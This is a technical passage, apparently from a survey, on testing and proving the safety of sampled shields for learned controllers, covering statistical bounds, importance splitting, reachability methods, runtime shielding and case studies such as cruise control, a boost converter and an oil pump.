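A stricter test is to search for a policy that causes an accident while obeying the shield. UPPAAL Stratego could do this with its ordinary learning method if the tester rewarded accidents instead of penalising them. The tester would then run the learned policy in a separate test, where any accident would reveal a fault in the shield. A test without accidents would still not give a bound for all policies, because the learner may have missed a dangerous one. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 paper reports such a search.

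Rare accidents make the search difficult because a learner that never sees one has nothing to learn from. The tester can also reward the learner for reaching states close to an accident, such as a ball with little energy. This works less well when an accident happens without warning, as when a robot drives between the simulated paths and hits a narrow post.

UPPAAL has a related technique for simpler models. In *Randomized reachability analysis in UPPAAL*, Kiviriga, Larsen and Nyman (2022) search for safety violations with fast random exploration and recommend leaving computationally demanding symbolic verification until the end of development. They tested the technique on timed automata and on stopwatch automata, whose clocks can pause. Random search can find errors in a model but cannot prove that it has none, and the final symbolic check is not available for most hybrid systems that need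 a sampled shield.

### Sampling policies

Another approach is to test many policies instead of one. In the verification literature a policy is often called a scheduler, and Legay, Sedwards and colleagues showed how to sample schedulers without storing them in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013). The seed of a random-number generator stands for the whole policy. D'Argenio and colleagues describe a version that works as follows:

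1. Draw a 32-bit number σ at random.
2. In each state s with k permitted actions, combine σ with s and apply a hash function, which turns the combination into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. Divide that number by k and use the remainder to choose the action.
4. Estimate the accident probability of this policy from a number of runs.
5. Repeat with a new σ.

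The same σ and s always give the same action, so each σ defines a fixed policy, however many states the system has. A policy that makes a new random choice each time can take different actions in the same state.

This advantage disappears if the states are continuous. A ball almost never returns to exactly the same height and velocity, so the hash function would produce a new, seemingly random choice at almost every decision. The tester can instead hash a coarse region containing the state. With ten regions and two permitted actions in each, there are 1,024 policies, and 5,000 random draws of σ would have less than a 1% chance of missing any particular one. With 1,000 regions, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, far more than the 4.3 billion values of σ. Nearly all the sampled policies would choose each action in about half the regions, so the sample would almost certainly not include a policy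 that never hits the ball unless forced.

The statistical bound must also allow for the number of policies tested. If a tester runs each of 1,000 policies 10,000 times without an accident, the 99% bound for all of them together is 0.0012, compared with 0.00053 for a single policy. The joint bound covers only those 1,000 policies. D'Argenio and colleagues stress that there is always a chance that a sampling method that treats the model as a black box has missed the best policy. It may also have missed the most dangerous one.

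Later methods are designed to use simulations more efficiently. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) uses "smart sampling", which improves on giving every policy the same number of runs, and assigns a total reward to each run. In a shield test, the reward could be the lowest energy the ball reached, which would let the tester compare policies before any of them had caused an accident.

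### Estimating rare accidents

Ordinary simulation is inefficient for a policy whose accidents are rare. If the accident probability is one in a million, a million runs contain one accident on average, and the typical error of the estimate is as large as the probability. In *Importance Splitting in Uppaal*, Larsen, Legay and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that basic statistical model checking cannot reliably estimate the probabilities of such rare events, and they investigate how to add importance splitting to Uppaal.

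Importance splitting divides the path to an accident into stages. As Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards, in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, explain, the accident probability is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(accident) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(accident | last stage).

For the ball, the stages could be lower and lower energies. The tester first simulates 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states, and so on. If there are six stages, the last being the accident, and a tenth of the runs succeed at each, the estimated probability of an accident is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This estimate takes 6,000 partial runs and has a typical error of about 23%, if the errors of the six fractions are independent. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million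 runs for the same precision.

Riley, Koutsoukos and Riley apply a variant to hybrid systems. They surround the unsafe set with larger and larger sets, and when a run crosses into a smaller set, they split it into several copies. Each run begins with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of initial runs, and its copies share its weight equally. For example, if a run with a weight of 0.001 splits into ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0001. The total weight of the copies that reach the unsafe set estimates the probability of reaching it.

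*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) emphasises that the saving depends on choosing good stages. The system must also have some randomness left after a split, because otherwise all the copies behave identically. The ball's bounces and a random agent's choices provide this randomness, but a deterministic agent controlling a deterministic tank would not. Defining the stages by how close a state is to the cells the shield marks as unsafe would direct the runs towards those cells, but the faults are in cells that the shield wrongly marks as safe.

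Importance sampling instead changes the probabilities in the model and corrects for the change afterwards. Normally, half of the ball's bounces fall in the worse half of the range. If the tester raises this share to 90%, a series of ten such bounces becomes about 360 times as common, so the tester weights each run that contains one by about 1/360. *Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) develops the idea for timed models and steers simulations away from dead ends.

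Both techniques estimate the accident probability of the policy under test. They can find an accident that ordinary runs of this policy would take years to produce, but the tester still has to search separately for more dangerous policies.

### Repairing a shield and testing it again

When a test finds an accident, the obvious repair is to forbid the action that led to it in the cell where that action was taken, and then solve the safety game again. Repeating the same test after this repair can give a false bound.

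If a shield has 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes an accident in one run out of a million, the accident probability is about 0.001, and about ten runs in a test of 10,000 end in accidents. The tester repairs those ten faults and repeats the test with the same random numbers. The runs that were clean before mostly repeat exactly, and the other ten are now clean too. With no accidents in 10,000 runs, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.00053. But 990 faults remain, and the true accident probability is 0.00099, almost twice the bound.

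The formula fails because it requires the runs to be independent of the shield, and the tester has just changed the shield to suit these runs. With new random numbers, the repaired shield would have about ten accidents in 10,000 runs, and the chance of a test with no accidents would be about one in 20,000.

New runs remove this error, but a tester who keeps repairing the shield until it passes gives it several chances to pass by luck. If each round has a 0.5% chance of producing a bound that is too low, the chance of at least one such bound in 20 rounds can reach about 10%. To allow for an unknown number of rounds, the tester can divide the total permitted error among them, as D'Argenio and colleagues do for successive batches of policies. The first round gets half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the sum never exceeds the total. If the total is 1% and the shield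 passes in the fifth round with 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.00088 instead of 0.00053.

The old runs are still useful for checking that a repair prevents the accidents that prompted it. They just cannot count towards N.

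## Ways to add a guarantee to a sampled shield

A test without accidents supports only claims about the policy and starting states tested. Keeping a system safe under every policy that obeys the shield requires a guarantee about the moves in the safety game or about each action the controller takes, and four approaches offer one.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
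| Enclose all successors of each cell | Equations that a reachability tool can handle | The model is safe in every run | Hours or days of computation |
| Widen each simulated result | A known limit on how fast nearby states separate | The model is safe in every run | Extra caution, and special treatment of jumps |
| Bound the share of missed successors | Independent random starting states | The game lacks at most a stated share of successors | Thousands of simulations per cell, and no direct bound for a whole run |
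| Check each action during operation | A backup policy with a proven safe region | The risk stays below a limit, per step or per run | Many simulations before every decision |

### Enclosing every successor

A reachability tool starts from a whole cell instead of single points. It advances this set of states in small time steps, and for each step computes a simple shape that contains every state the system could have reached. At the time of the next decision, it records a move to every cell that the final shape touches. The shape may be too large, but it leaves out no reachable state, so Section 1's theorem applies to the resulting shield.

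Brorholt and colleagues did this for the bouncing ball with the tool JuliaReach. They replaced the probabilities in the model with ranges, so the tool had to cover every bounce in which the ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed.

| Method | Cell width | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, n = 4 | 0.01 | 19 min | Shield, no unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 0.01 | 41 h 5 min | Shield, safe by construction |
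| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 0.01 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state considered unsafe |
| JuliaReach | 0.02 | not reported | No shield |

The proof took about 130 times as long as the sampling. The grid has 3.6 million cells and two actions, so the tool had to solve 7.2 million reachability problems, at about 20 milliseconds each.

Doubling the time step cut the computing time by less than half and made the result useless. A ball falling at 10 m/s covers 2 cm, or two cell widths, in 0.002 seconds, so a shape that encloses its motion during a single step can extend over several cells. Near the edge of the safe set, a few moves that the real system cannot make can cause one cell after another to be removed from the set, until the initial state is removed too.

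A designer might accept 41 hours of computation for a shield that only has to be computed once. But a third variable with 100 intervals would multiply the number of problems by 100, and solving them would take 171 days even if each problem took no longer than before.

Another way to enclose successors is the set-based Euler method, which Larsen, Le Coënt and colleagues used for continuous systems. They obtained a safe strategy from it and then a near-optimal controller that obeys this strategy. Euler's method follows a trajectory by assuming its current rate of change stays constant for a short time. The set-based version surrounds the starting point with a ball of states and calculates how large the ball must be at the end of that time to contain every trajectory that started inside it. The new radius must cover both the distance between the trajectories and the error of Euler's method.

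For example, suppose x′ = −x and x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. One Euler step of 0.1 time units takes the midpoint from 1 to 0.9, while the true value is 0.9048. Over the same time, the distance between trajectories shrinks by a factor of 0.905, so the radius falls from 0.1 to 0.0905. Adding the error of 0.0048 gives 0.0953, and every trajectory ends within that distance of 0.9. In a stable system like this one, the ball can shrink. Brorholt and colleagues say their sampling method applies to more general hybrid systems.

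### Widening each simulated result

The same reasoning can turn ordinary simulations into a proof. Suppose two states a distance d apart are never more than L × d apart after one control period under the same action. If a simulation takes s to s′, every state within r of s must end within L × r of s′.

The algorithm can use this rule by choosing r so that every state in the cell lies within r of some supporting point, and then recording a move to every cell within L × r of a simulated end state. The game then includes every real move. If the system is random, the algorithm also has to widen the result by the largest possible effect of the disturbance.

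This would have prevented the accident in the tank with one supporting point per cell. Filling raises every level by 2.5, so the distance between two levels stays the same and L = 1. The supporting point of the cell [1, 2) is at 1 and its successor is at 3.5. All other levels in the cell are less than 1 above the supporting point, so the cell's successors cover [3.5, 4.5). This interval extends beyond the limit of 4, and the algorithm correctly bars filling. Treating all cells this way gives the 13 moves of the exact game, which has no shield on this grid.

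That calculation used the fact that filling keeps the levels in order. A program given only L would have to widen the result in both directions, from 2.5 to 4.5. On the grid of width 0.5, the cell [1.5, 2) would then seem to overflow when filled and run dry when drained. After five passes no cells would remain, although the exact game has a shield on this grid. Placing the supporting point in the middle of the cell avoids this, because every level is then within 0.25 of it and the widened result is again exactly one cell.

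A growth bound improves the rule by giving each variable its own limit. For a ball in free flight, a difference in velocity stays the same over 0.1 seconds, and a difference in height grows by at most a tenth of the difference in velocity. In the earlier example of a cell of width 0.02, four corner simulations missed one of the ball's five possible successors. A simulation from the centre of that cell ends at a height of 5.170 metres and a velocity of 1.109 m/s. The growth bound adds 0.011 metres and 0.010 m/s on each side. The resulting box touches the five real successors and one cell that the ball cannot reach.

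One simulation per cell and action is therefore enough, compared with 16 in the experiment above. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool SCOTS does this by simulating the centre of a cell and building a box around the result.

### Why jumps defeat the rule

A jump can move two almost identical states far apart, as with the two balls on either side of a bounce, so no value of L is large enough. The 4-metre limit for hits has the same effect, because a hit sends a rising ball at 4 metres downward but does not affect one a millimetre lower.

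If the algorithm ignores this and uses the growth bound for free flight, it can miss moves just as plain sampling does. For example, in a cell covering heights from 3.9 to 4.05 metres, it would simulate a hit from the centre, at 3.975 metres, where the hit has no effect. The box around the result would contain only rising balls, although a third of the cell's states lead to a fast descent.

Splitting the cell at 4 metres fixes this. The hit has no effect on one side and always works on the other, so each part can have its own growth bound. The algorithm simulates at least one point in each part and widens the two results separately. It can still treat the parts as a single cell in the safety game, as long as it records the moves from both.

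Bounces need a different cut. A falling ball reaches the ground before the next decision if

p + 0.1v < 0.049,

where p is its height and v its velocity. The boundary is a sloping line in the plane of heights and velocities, so no grid of rectangles can follow it. The algorithm has to cut every cell that the line crosses. For the part in which the ball bounces, it also has to cover all possible losses of speed.

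All this requires knowing where the thresholds are. A user who has only a simulator may not know, and a threshold that affects only a small corner of a cell may not show up in any simulation.

### Growth bounds from data

If the equations are unknown, a growth bound has to come from simulations too. In *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) compute the smallest growth bound that fits all the sampled trajectories with a margin for cases not in the sample. With enough random samples, every possible case probably lies close to a sampled one, and a Lipschitz constant limits how much the two can differ.

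With 99% confidence, for example, the growth bound is valid across the whole state space and the finite model contains every real move. If designers repeated the whole procedure many times, they would get a correct model at least 99% of the time.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose each sample is a point in a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the margin covers gaps of up to 0.01. The probability that a random point lands that close to a given corner is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Even if the growth bound has only one unknown number, the theorem requires about 460 million samples for 99% confidence. A larger margin requires fewer samples but makes the shield more cautious.

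The Lipschitz constant is the weak point of the argument. Kazemi and colleagues estimate it with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to the largest possible one. If the system reacts very sharply in a small region the samples missed, the estimate will be too low and the stated confidence will not hold. The method also assumes the system's equations are locally Lipschitz, so it does not cover jumps such as bounces.

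Without a Lipschitz constant, random samples support a weaker conclusion. *Scen-Opt* (2026) presents a toolbox for calculating such conclusions and works through a growth bound for a system with three variables. With a margin of 0.067, the probability that a new sample violates the conditions used to fit the growth bound is at most 0.0103, at a confidence level of 99.9999%. The bound could still fail in a small part of the state space, and the controller might operate there.

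### Bounding the share of missed successors

A statistical bound can also apply directly to the moves, without any growth bound. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (Devonport, Saoud and Arcak, 2021) builds finite models that are "probably approximately correct". For every cell and action, the model omits at most a share μ of the successors, unless the samples are misleading, which happens with a small probability δ.

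The bound follows from a short argument. Suppose the algorithm simulates M starting states drawn at random from a cell. If a particular set of cells leaves out more than a share μ of the successors, the chance that all M simulations nevertheless end in this set is less than (1 − μ)ᴹ. Adding up these chances for all the sets the algorithm could have recorded shows that

M ≥ (1/μ) × ln(number of possible sets / δ)

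simulations are enough. To make the statement hold for the whole grid at once, Devonport and colleagues divide δ by the number of cells times the number of actions.

Suppose the ball's grid has 900,000 cells and two actions, and the designer wants a missed share of at most 1% with an overall confidence of 99%. If every cell's successors lie among ten known candidates, there are 1,024 possible sets of successors, and the formula requires about 2,600 simulations for each cell and action. All 4.7 billion simulations would take about an hour and a half on the ball's simulator. The theorem covers deterministic systems, but a designer can treat the random loss of speed in a bounce as another coordinate of the starting state.

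This approach needs no Lipschitz constant, so jumps do not invalidate it. The starting states must be random and independent, so the evenly spaced supporting points of UPPAAL Coshy do not qualify, however many there are.

Peper and colleagues use a bound that covers the whole grid instead of each cell. They draw states at random from the entire state space, simulate one step from each, and count the number c of moves that have occurred exactly once. If many moves have occurred only once, there are probably others that have not occurred at all. After N simulations, the total probability of all unseen moves is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

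c/N + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ)/N).

In one case study by Peper and colleagues, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. After about 1.4 million simulations on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, the bound fell below 1%, with 99% confidence. They conclude that the model then contains every move that has a probability of at least 1%.

This grid has no such moves, however, because a random state falls into any given cell with a probability of only 0.01%, and no single move can be more likely than that. The bound would hold even if the model lacked all the moves from 100 of the 10,000 cells. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take at least 12 billion simulations, and even then the guarantee would cover only moves that occur from every state in a cell.

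### Boxes, polytopes and samples

The guide by Peper and colleagues covers the first three approaches in the table at the start of this section, though for systems whose controller is already fixed. They list leaving out possible moves as a typical error in building finite models, and they present sampling as an option for systems that are strongly nonlinear or whose equations are unknown. They also compare sampling with enclosing the successors in either a box with sides parallel to the axes or a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can fit them more closely.

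| System | Method | Time to build | Average successors per cell | Safe cells recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | Box | 0.2 s | 4.6 | 84% |
| | Polytope | 2.5 s | 4.4 | 89% |
| | Sampling | 2.2 s | 3.8 | 90% |
| Unicycle | Box | 9 s | 9.6 | 22% |
| | Polytope | 162 s | 8.7 | 22% |
| | Sampling | 43 s | 6.7 | 27% |

The unicycle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its grid has 216,000 cells. "Safe" in the last column means that the system meets its whole requirement, including reaching the goal, from anywhere in the cell.

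The last column counts correct positive verdicts but not the unsafe cells a method wrongly accepted, so it doesn't by itself show that sampling's higher figures mean better performance, as Peper and colleagues believe. Sampling leads partly because it has no false moves, but missing moves could also have contributed.

They also tried to make the enclosures less cautious by refining the grid. Whenever the model contained a violation that the real system could not produce, they split the cells along its path. For the car, this increased the number of cells from 400 to about 6,500 and the share of safe cells recognised from 8% to 43%, but the refinement took 77 minutes with boxes. A uniform grid of 10,000 cells reached 84% in 0.2 seconds, so a finer uniform grid was the better choice for this system, which has only two variables.

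### From a missed share to the risk of a run

A small missed share in every cell does not guarantee a small risk per run, partly because risks add up over the run. Keeping the total risk below 1% over the ball's 1,200 decisions allows only about 0.0008% per decision. For a missed share that small, the formula of Devonport and colleagues requires about 3.1 million simulations per cell and action, which would take 78 days for the ball.

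Even this calculation assumes that the system visits all parts of a cell equally often, which a controlled system rarely does. Suppose filling a tank causes an overflow only from levels between 1.99 and 2, which is 1% of the cell [1, 2). A float switch always stops the inflow at 3.495, and draining then lowers the level by 1.5, so the tank always enters the cell at 1.995. If the model lacks the overflow and the shield allows filling, then filling on any visit causes an overflow, even though the model missed only 1% of the cell.

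A learning agent can make this mismatch worse, because training steers it toward states where it can better meet its objective. The missed share applies to states drawn at random before the agent existed, but the agent's policy determines which states occur later. Devonport and colleagues limit their guarantees to tasks of bounded length, but that alone does not remove the mismatch.

*Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024) addresses this problem for deterministic systems with random starting states. Bounds from independently sampled transitions cover only properties of single steps, so the method samples behaviours over several steps and bounds the probability that the system behaves in a way the finite model does not contain. It requires no limit on how fast nearby states separate. The bound still depends on how the samples were drawn, and the first part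 of the work covers only a finite number of steps.

### Checking actions during operation

A controller can also run simulations while it operates, starting from the system's current state. It then needs no partition, and gaps between supporting points no longer matter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) proposed using such simulations to switch between a learned policy and a backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) extended the method to random disturbances.

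Their backup policy has a region in which it can keep the system safe forever. A car that has stopped, for example, can hold its brakes. At each decision, the shield does the following:

1. Simulate the action that the learned policy proposes, with random disturbances.
2. Continue the simulation under the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. Count the simulation as a success if the system reaches the safe region without first becoming unsafe.
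4. Repeat this K times. If all K simulations succeed, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, use the backup policy.

If the true chance of failure is more than ε, the probability that all K simulations succeed is less than (1 − ε)ᴷ. The shield uses a K large enough to make this bound at most δ. Bastani and colleagues measured the time per decision for a pole balanced on a cart and compared it with that of an earlier method, which uses samples to estimate whole sets of reachable states.

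| ε and δ | K | Time per decision | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | 12 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 57 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

The new method is much faster, but 0.39 seconds is still too long for a controller like the ball's player, which decides every 0.1 seconds. Running the simulations in parallel would help.

These settings limit the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. To guarantee an unlimited run, Bastani and colleagues shrink ε and δ in proportion to 1/t² at the t-th decision, which keeps their sums finite. If ε and δ each sum to 0.05, the 1,200th decision would need about 840 million simulations. For a run of exactly 1,200 decisions, the shield could divide each total equally among them, but each decision would still need about 242,000 simulations, or 27 minutes at the speed in the table. Bastani and colleagues expect practical versions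 to keep ε and δ constant and accept the guarantee per step.

All the shielded runs stayed safe in tests on the cart and on a bicycle that had to avoid obstacles. Each test had only 100 runs, enough to bound the accident probability at about 5%. In about half of the bicycle's runs, the backup policy took over and the bicycle made no further progress.

The theorem assumes a known model, bounded disturbances, and smooth dynamics around the points where the system can rest. Some experiments went beyond these assumptions. Bastani and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and for two simulated walking robots they had to estimate the safe region heuristically. The method does not directly apply to the bouncing ball, because a ball at rest is in an unsafe state. Applying it would first require a proof that a policy such as hitting at every opportunity keeps the ball bouncing from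 some set of high-energy states.

### Learned backup policies

In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the system learns a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever becoming unsafe. The shield allows an action if this probability stays below a limit when the backup policy takes over afterwards. The per-step limits add up to at most the risk permitted for the whole run. The guarantee holds for any learned task policy, but its strength depends on how the shield obtains the probabilities.

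If the transition probabilities are known, the shield can calculate the risk exactly, and the guarantee applies from the beginning of training. If the shield estimates them from experience, the guarantee applies only after the agent has tried every action often enough in every state. The required number of visits is of the order of

(H/ε)² × S × ln(A × S/δ),

where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10,000 states, two actions, H = 100, and ε and δ both 0.01, this is more than 10 trillion visits to every state and action. In the third version, the shield learns the risk directly, without a model, and the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

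All three versions apply to finite systems, and the last two also assume that the risk of a dangerous choice becomes apparent within H steps. Like the shields of Heck and colleagues, the strongest version needs exact probabilities, which a grid of cells does not provide. For large systems, Goodall and Belardinelli use a neural network to predict what will happen, so the safety guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are.

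Goodall and Belardinelli tested the exact version against ProbShield, an earlier shield that also requires known probabilities. In a media-streaming task that required 96% of runs to be safe, ProbShield kept 99.0% safe. The new shield achieved a better return, but only 95.1% of its runs were safe, with a reported uncertainty of 0.9 percentage points. They attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

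## Cruise control, a power converter and an oil pump

Brorholt and colleagues also built sampled shields for three systems that engineers have to control: a car that follows another car, a circuit that raises a voltage, and a pump that supplies a machine with oil. Earlier researchers had found provably safe controllers for the car and the pump, so these two examples also show the advantages and disadvantages of sampling.

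| | Cruise control | Converter | Oil pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | speeds of both cars, gap between them | inductor current, output voltage, load resistance | oil volume, time in the cycle, pump on or off, time since the last switch |
| Actions | accelerate, hold speed, brake | store energy, release it | pump on, pump off |
| Disturbance | the front car's driving | the load | random variation in consumption |
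| Safety limit | no collision | 14.5 to 15.5 V | 4.9 to 25.1 litres |
| Cost | accumulated gap | accumulated voltage error plus number of switches | accumulated oil volume |

### How much room a following car needs

The controlled car, Ego, drives behind another car, Front. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the limits used in the earlier studies. As in the line of cars described earlier, speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, and each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once a second. Here the gap must stay above 5 metres, and Ego chooses first, so Front can always respond in the most harmful way.

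The worst Front can do is brake until it is reversing at 10 m/s and then keep reversing. Ego's best response is to brake until it is reversing just as fast. To someone moving backwards at 10 m/s alongside the road, both cars would seem to be braking to a stop. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² from a speed V covers V²/4 metres before it stops. If Ego has speed e and Front a lower speed f, Ego therefore needs a gap of more than

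5 + ((e + 10)² − (f + 10)²)/4 metres.

Ego also has to allow for the coming second, in which it carries out its chosen action while Front brakes. If both cars are driving at 10 m/s, the calculation gives:

| Ego's action | Speeds a second later (Ego, Front) | Gap lost in that second | Gap lost afterwards | Gap needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 12, 8 | 2 m | 40 m | over 47 m |
| Hold speed | 10, 8 | 1 m | 19 m | over 25 m |
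| Brake | 8, 8 | 0 m | 0 m | over 5 m |

Ashok and colleagues wrote this reasoning as a short C function. It tries accelerating, holding speed and braking, in that order, and takes the first action that leaves more than 5 metres in the worst case. As a decision tree, the function has 25 nodes. UPPAAL Stratego had computed a strategy for the same car as a list of 5.9 million entries, which a standard tree-learning algorithm reduced to a decision tree with 2,713 nodes.

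### The 2015 strategy and the sampled shield

According to UPPAAL's website, which presents the 2015 version, UPPAAL Tiga computes the safety strategy, and the manual work is building the integer model of the cars. The strategy in the earlier studies was therefore less hand-made than Brorholt and colleagues suggest.

The integer model matches the continuous one exactly at every full second. Accelerations are constant within each second, so the gap changes by the average of the relative speeds at the start and end of that second. All accelerations are even numbers, so this average is a whole number whenever the speeds are.

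Under random driving, the gap fell to 5 metres or less within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs. The safe strategy prevents this but lets Ego fall far behind. With random choices among the safe actions, the average gap after 100 seconds was 138 metres. Stratego then learned which safe actions keep Ego close, and the average fell to 24 metres. There is little room for improvement because, when both cars drive at s m/s, the formula above requires a gap of more than s + 15 metres for Ego to hold its speed.

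The integer model does not account for fractional gaps and speeds, or for the gap shrinking between decisions. If Ego is closing in at 2 m/s when it brakes and Front accelerates, the gap half a second later is half a metre smaller than at the decisions before and after. To address both problems, Ashok and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on each variable with the set-based Euler method, rounded them outwards to whole numbers, and solved the resulting game with Tiga. The strategy is then safe for all values and at all times, but it keeps Ego further back. The learned controller's accumulated gap rose from 1,855 to 2,627.

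The sampled shield does not need an integer model or a formula for braking distances, because solving the safety game backwards from collisions gives these distances. Braking from 20 m/s to −10 m/s takes 15 seconds, so small errors can build up over 15 decisions. With cells of width 1, the opponent in the safety game can shift the gap by up to a metre and each speed by up to 1 m/s at every decision. The initial state counted as unsafe on that grid, but cells of width 0.5 gave a usable shield.

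Brorholt and colleagues show part of this shield for an Ego that is standing still. If Front is close or reversing fast, Ego must reverse. At somewhat larger distances, Ego may stay still but not accelerate. The formula gives the same pattern. When both cars are standing still, Ego needs a gap of more than 15 metres to stay still and more than 27 to accelerate. If Front is reversing at 10 m/s, Ego needs more than 40 metres to stay still.

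The sampled shield saves the work of building an abstraction. Unlike the strategy of Ashok and colleagues, however, it is not proven safe and does not cover the time between decisions.

Both approaches use a simple model of traffic. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, a 2018 paper on lane changes, notes that the 2015 model has one lane and two cars, while on a real motorway cars from other lanes can move in front of Ego. Suppose Ego is driving at 20 m/s and a car cuts in 30 metres ahead at 10 m/s. By the formula, Ego would need more than 130 metres even if it braked at once, so no action is safe. The distance is this large because the model allows Front, the car ahead, to brake and then reverse towards Ego at 10 m/s. A more realistic limit on Front's behaviour would shorten the distance, but a shield would still need information about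 cars in other lanes.

### Making the strategy smaller without making it unsafe

Ashok and colleagues also found a safe way to simplify a strategy. Each leaf of their decision trees contains only the actions allowed in every state it covers, which ordinary fitted trees don't guarantee. The algorithm can then stop splitting early, or merge two neighbouring leaves that share an allowed action. The simplified strategy may forbid some safe actions, but it never allows one that the original forbids.

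For the car, two rounds of merging, combined with a rule against splitting groups of fewer than ten states, reduced the final tree from 2,713 nodes to 1,249 but increased the accumulated gap from 2,627 to 4,210. Raising the limit from ten states to twenty shrank the tree only slightly more, to 1,131 nodes, while the gap jumped to 14,039. A designer therefore has to measure the performance of each simplified strategy, even though its safety is not in doubt.

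### Raising 10 volts to 15

A boost converter raises a voltage by switching between two modes. In the first, current from the source builds up in an inductor, a coil that stores energy in its magnetic field. A capacitor alone supplies the load, so the output voltage falls. In the second mode, the inductor releases its energy into the output. In an ideal converter, the output voltage equals the input voltage divided by the share of time spent in the second mode. To turn 10 V into 15 V, it has to spend two thirds of the time in that mode.

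The shield must keep the output between 14.5 and 15.5 V. Storing energy lowers the output voltage at first, so the shield has to make the converter store energy before the voltage gets too close to the lower limit. If the output has already fallen to 14.6 V and there is little current in the inductor, releasing energy cannot supply the load, and storing it lets the voltage fall further.

Within these limits, the learned controller balances accuracy against switching, since frequent switching keeps the voltage close to 15 V but each switch adds to the penalty. The penalty covers a run of 120 microseconds, which leaves hardly any time for computation between decisions. Larsen warns that computing a strategy during operation may be too slow for power electronics. A shield computed in advance only has to look up the current cell.

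The finest grid for the converter had 7 million cells of width 0.01. With four supporting points per dimension, the shield took 1 hour 19 minutes to compute. (On the coarsest grid, the shield's existence depended on missed transitions.)

### Keeping a machine supplied with oil

The oil pump comes from the German company HYDAC. A machine draws oil from an accumulator, a vessel in which gas keeps the oil under pressure, and a pump refills it at 2.2 litres per second. The machine's consumption repeats every 20 seconds:

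| Seconds into the cycle | 2–4 | 8–10 | 10–12 | 14–16 | 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litres per second | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

At other times the machine uses no oil. Each of these rates can vary by 0.1 litres per second. The volume must stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, and the pump has to wait at least two seconds between switches. A low volume is better, because high pressure uses more energy and wears out the machine.

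The machine uses 14.2 litres per cycle, so the pump has to run for about 6.5 of every 20 seconds. The difficult period is from 10 to 12 seconds, when the machine can use up to 2.6 litres per second, more than the pump delivers. Even with the pump on, the volume can fall by 0.8 litres.

*Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers* (Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, 2009) describes two controllers that HYDAC had considered. The simpler one turns the pump on when the volume of oil in the accumulator falls to a lower limit and off when it rises to an upper limit. The lower limit must be at least 5.76 litres, which is the required minimum of 4.9 litres plus the 0.8 litres that the accumulator can lose with the pump on and 0.06 litres for errors in the volume sensor. This controller is safe, but it keeps far more oil there than necessary.

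HYDAC's "smart" controller, a 400-line program, plans the pump's switching times from measurements of the previous cycle. The company's simulations showed no unsafe behaviour, but its engineers could not prove that the controller was safe. Cassez and colleagues could not analyse the full program, so they checked a simplified version that always switches at the same times and found that it can break the safety limits after four cycles. The simplified version never corrects for variations in consumption, which can change the volume by up to a litre per cycle.

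### A proof from three tools

Cassez and colleagues used a separate tool for each part of their own solution: UPPAAL Tiga to find a controller, PHAVer to prove it safe, and Simulink to measure its performance. The plan was to solve the problem for a single cycle in such a way that the solution could be repeated forever:

1. Tiga searches for a range of starting volumes from which the controller can get through one cycle safely and end inside a slightly narrower range.
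2. For each starting volume in the range, Tiga chooses up to four times at which to switch the pump, keeping the accumulated volume as low as possible.
3. At the start of every cycle, the controller measures the volume once and follows the corresponding schedule.

Each cycle ends in the range where the next can start, so if one cycle is safe, all of them are. The narrower target range leaves a margin for errors.

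To make the game solvable, Cassez and colleagues rounded volumes to a tenth of a litre and let time advance in steps of one second or half a second. This limits the choices of both the controller and the machine. *Timed Controller Synthesis*, a later account of the same work by Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, points out that winning the game therefore doesn't prove that the real pump is safe.

PHAVer supplied the missing proof by computing all volumes that the continuous model can reach. The computation allowed for varying consumption, errors of 0.06 litres in measuring the volume, and errors of 0.01 seconds in switching the pump. One controller consisted of 14 schedules for starting volumes from 5.1 to 8.9 litres. Under all 14, the volume stayed above 4.96 litres and returned to the starting range at the end of the cycle.

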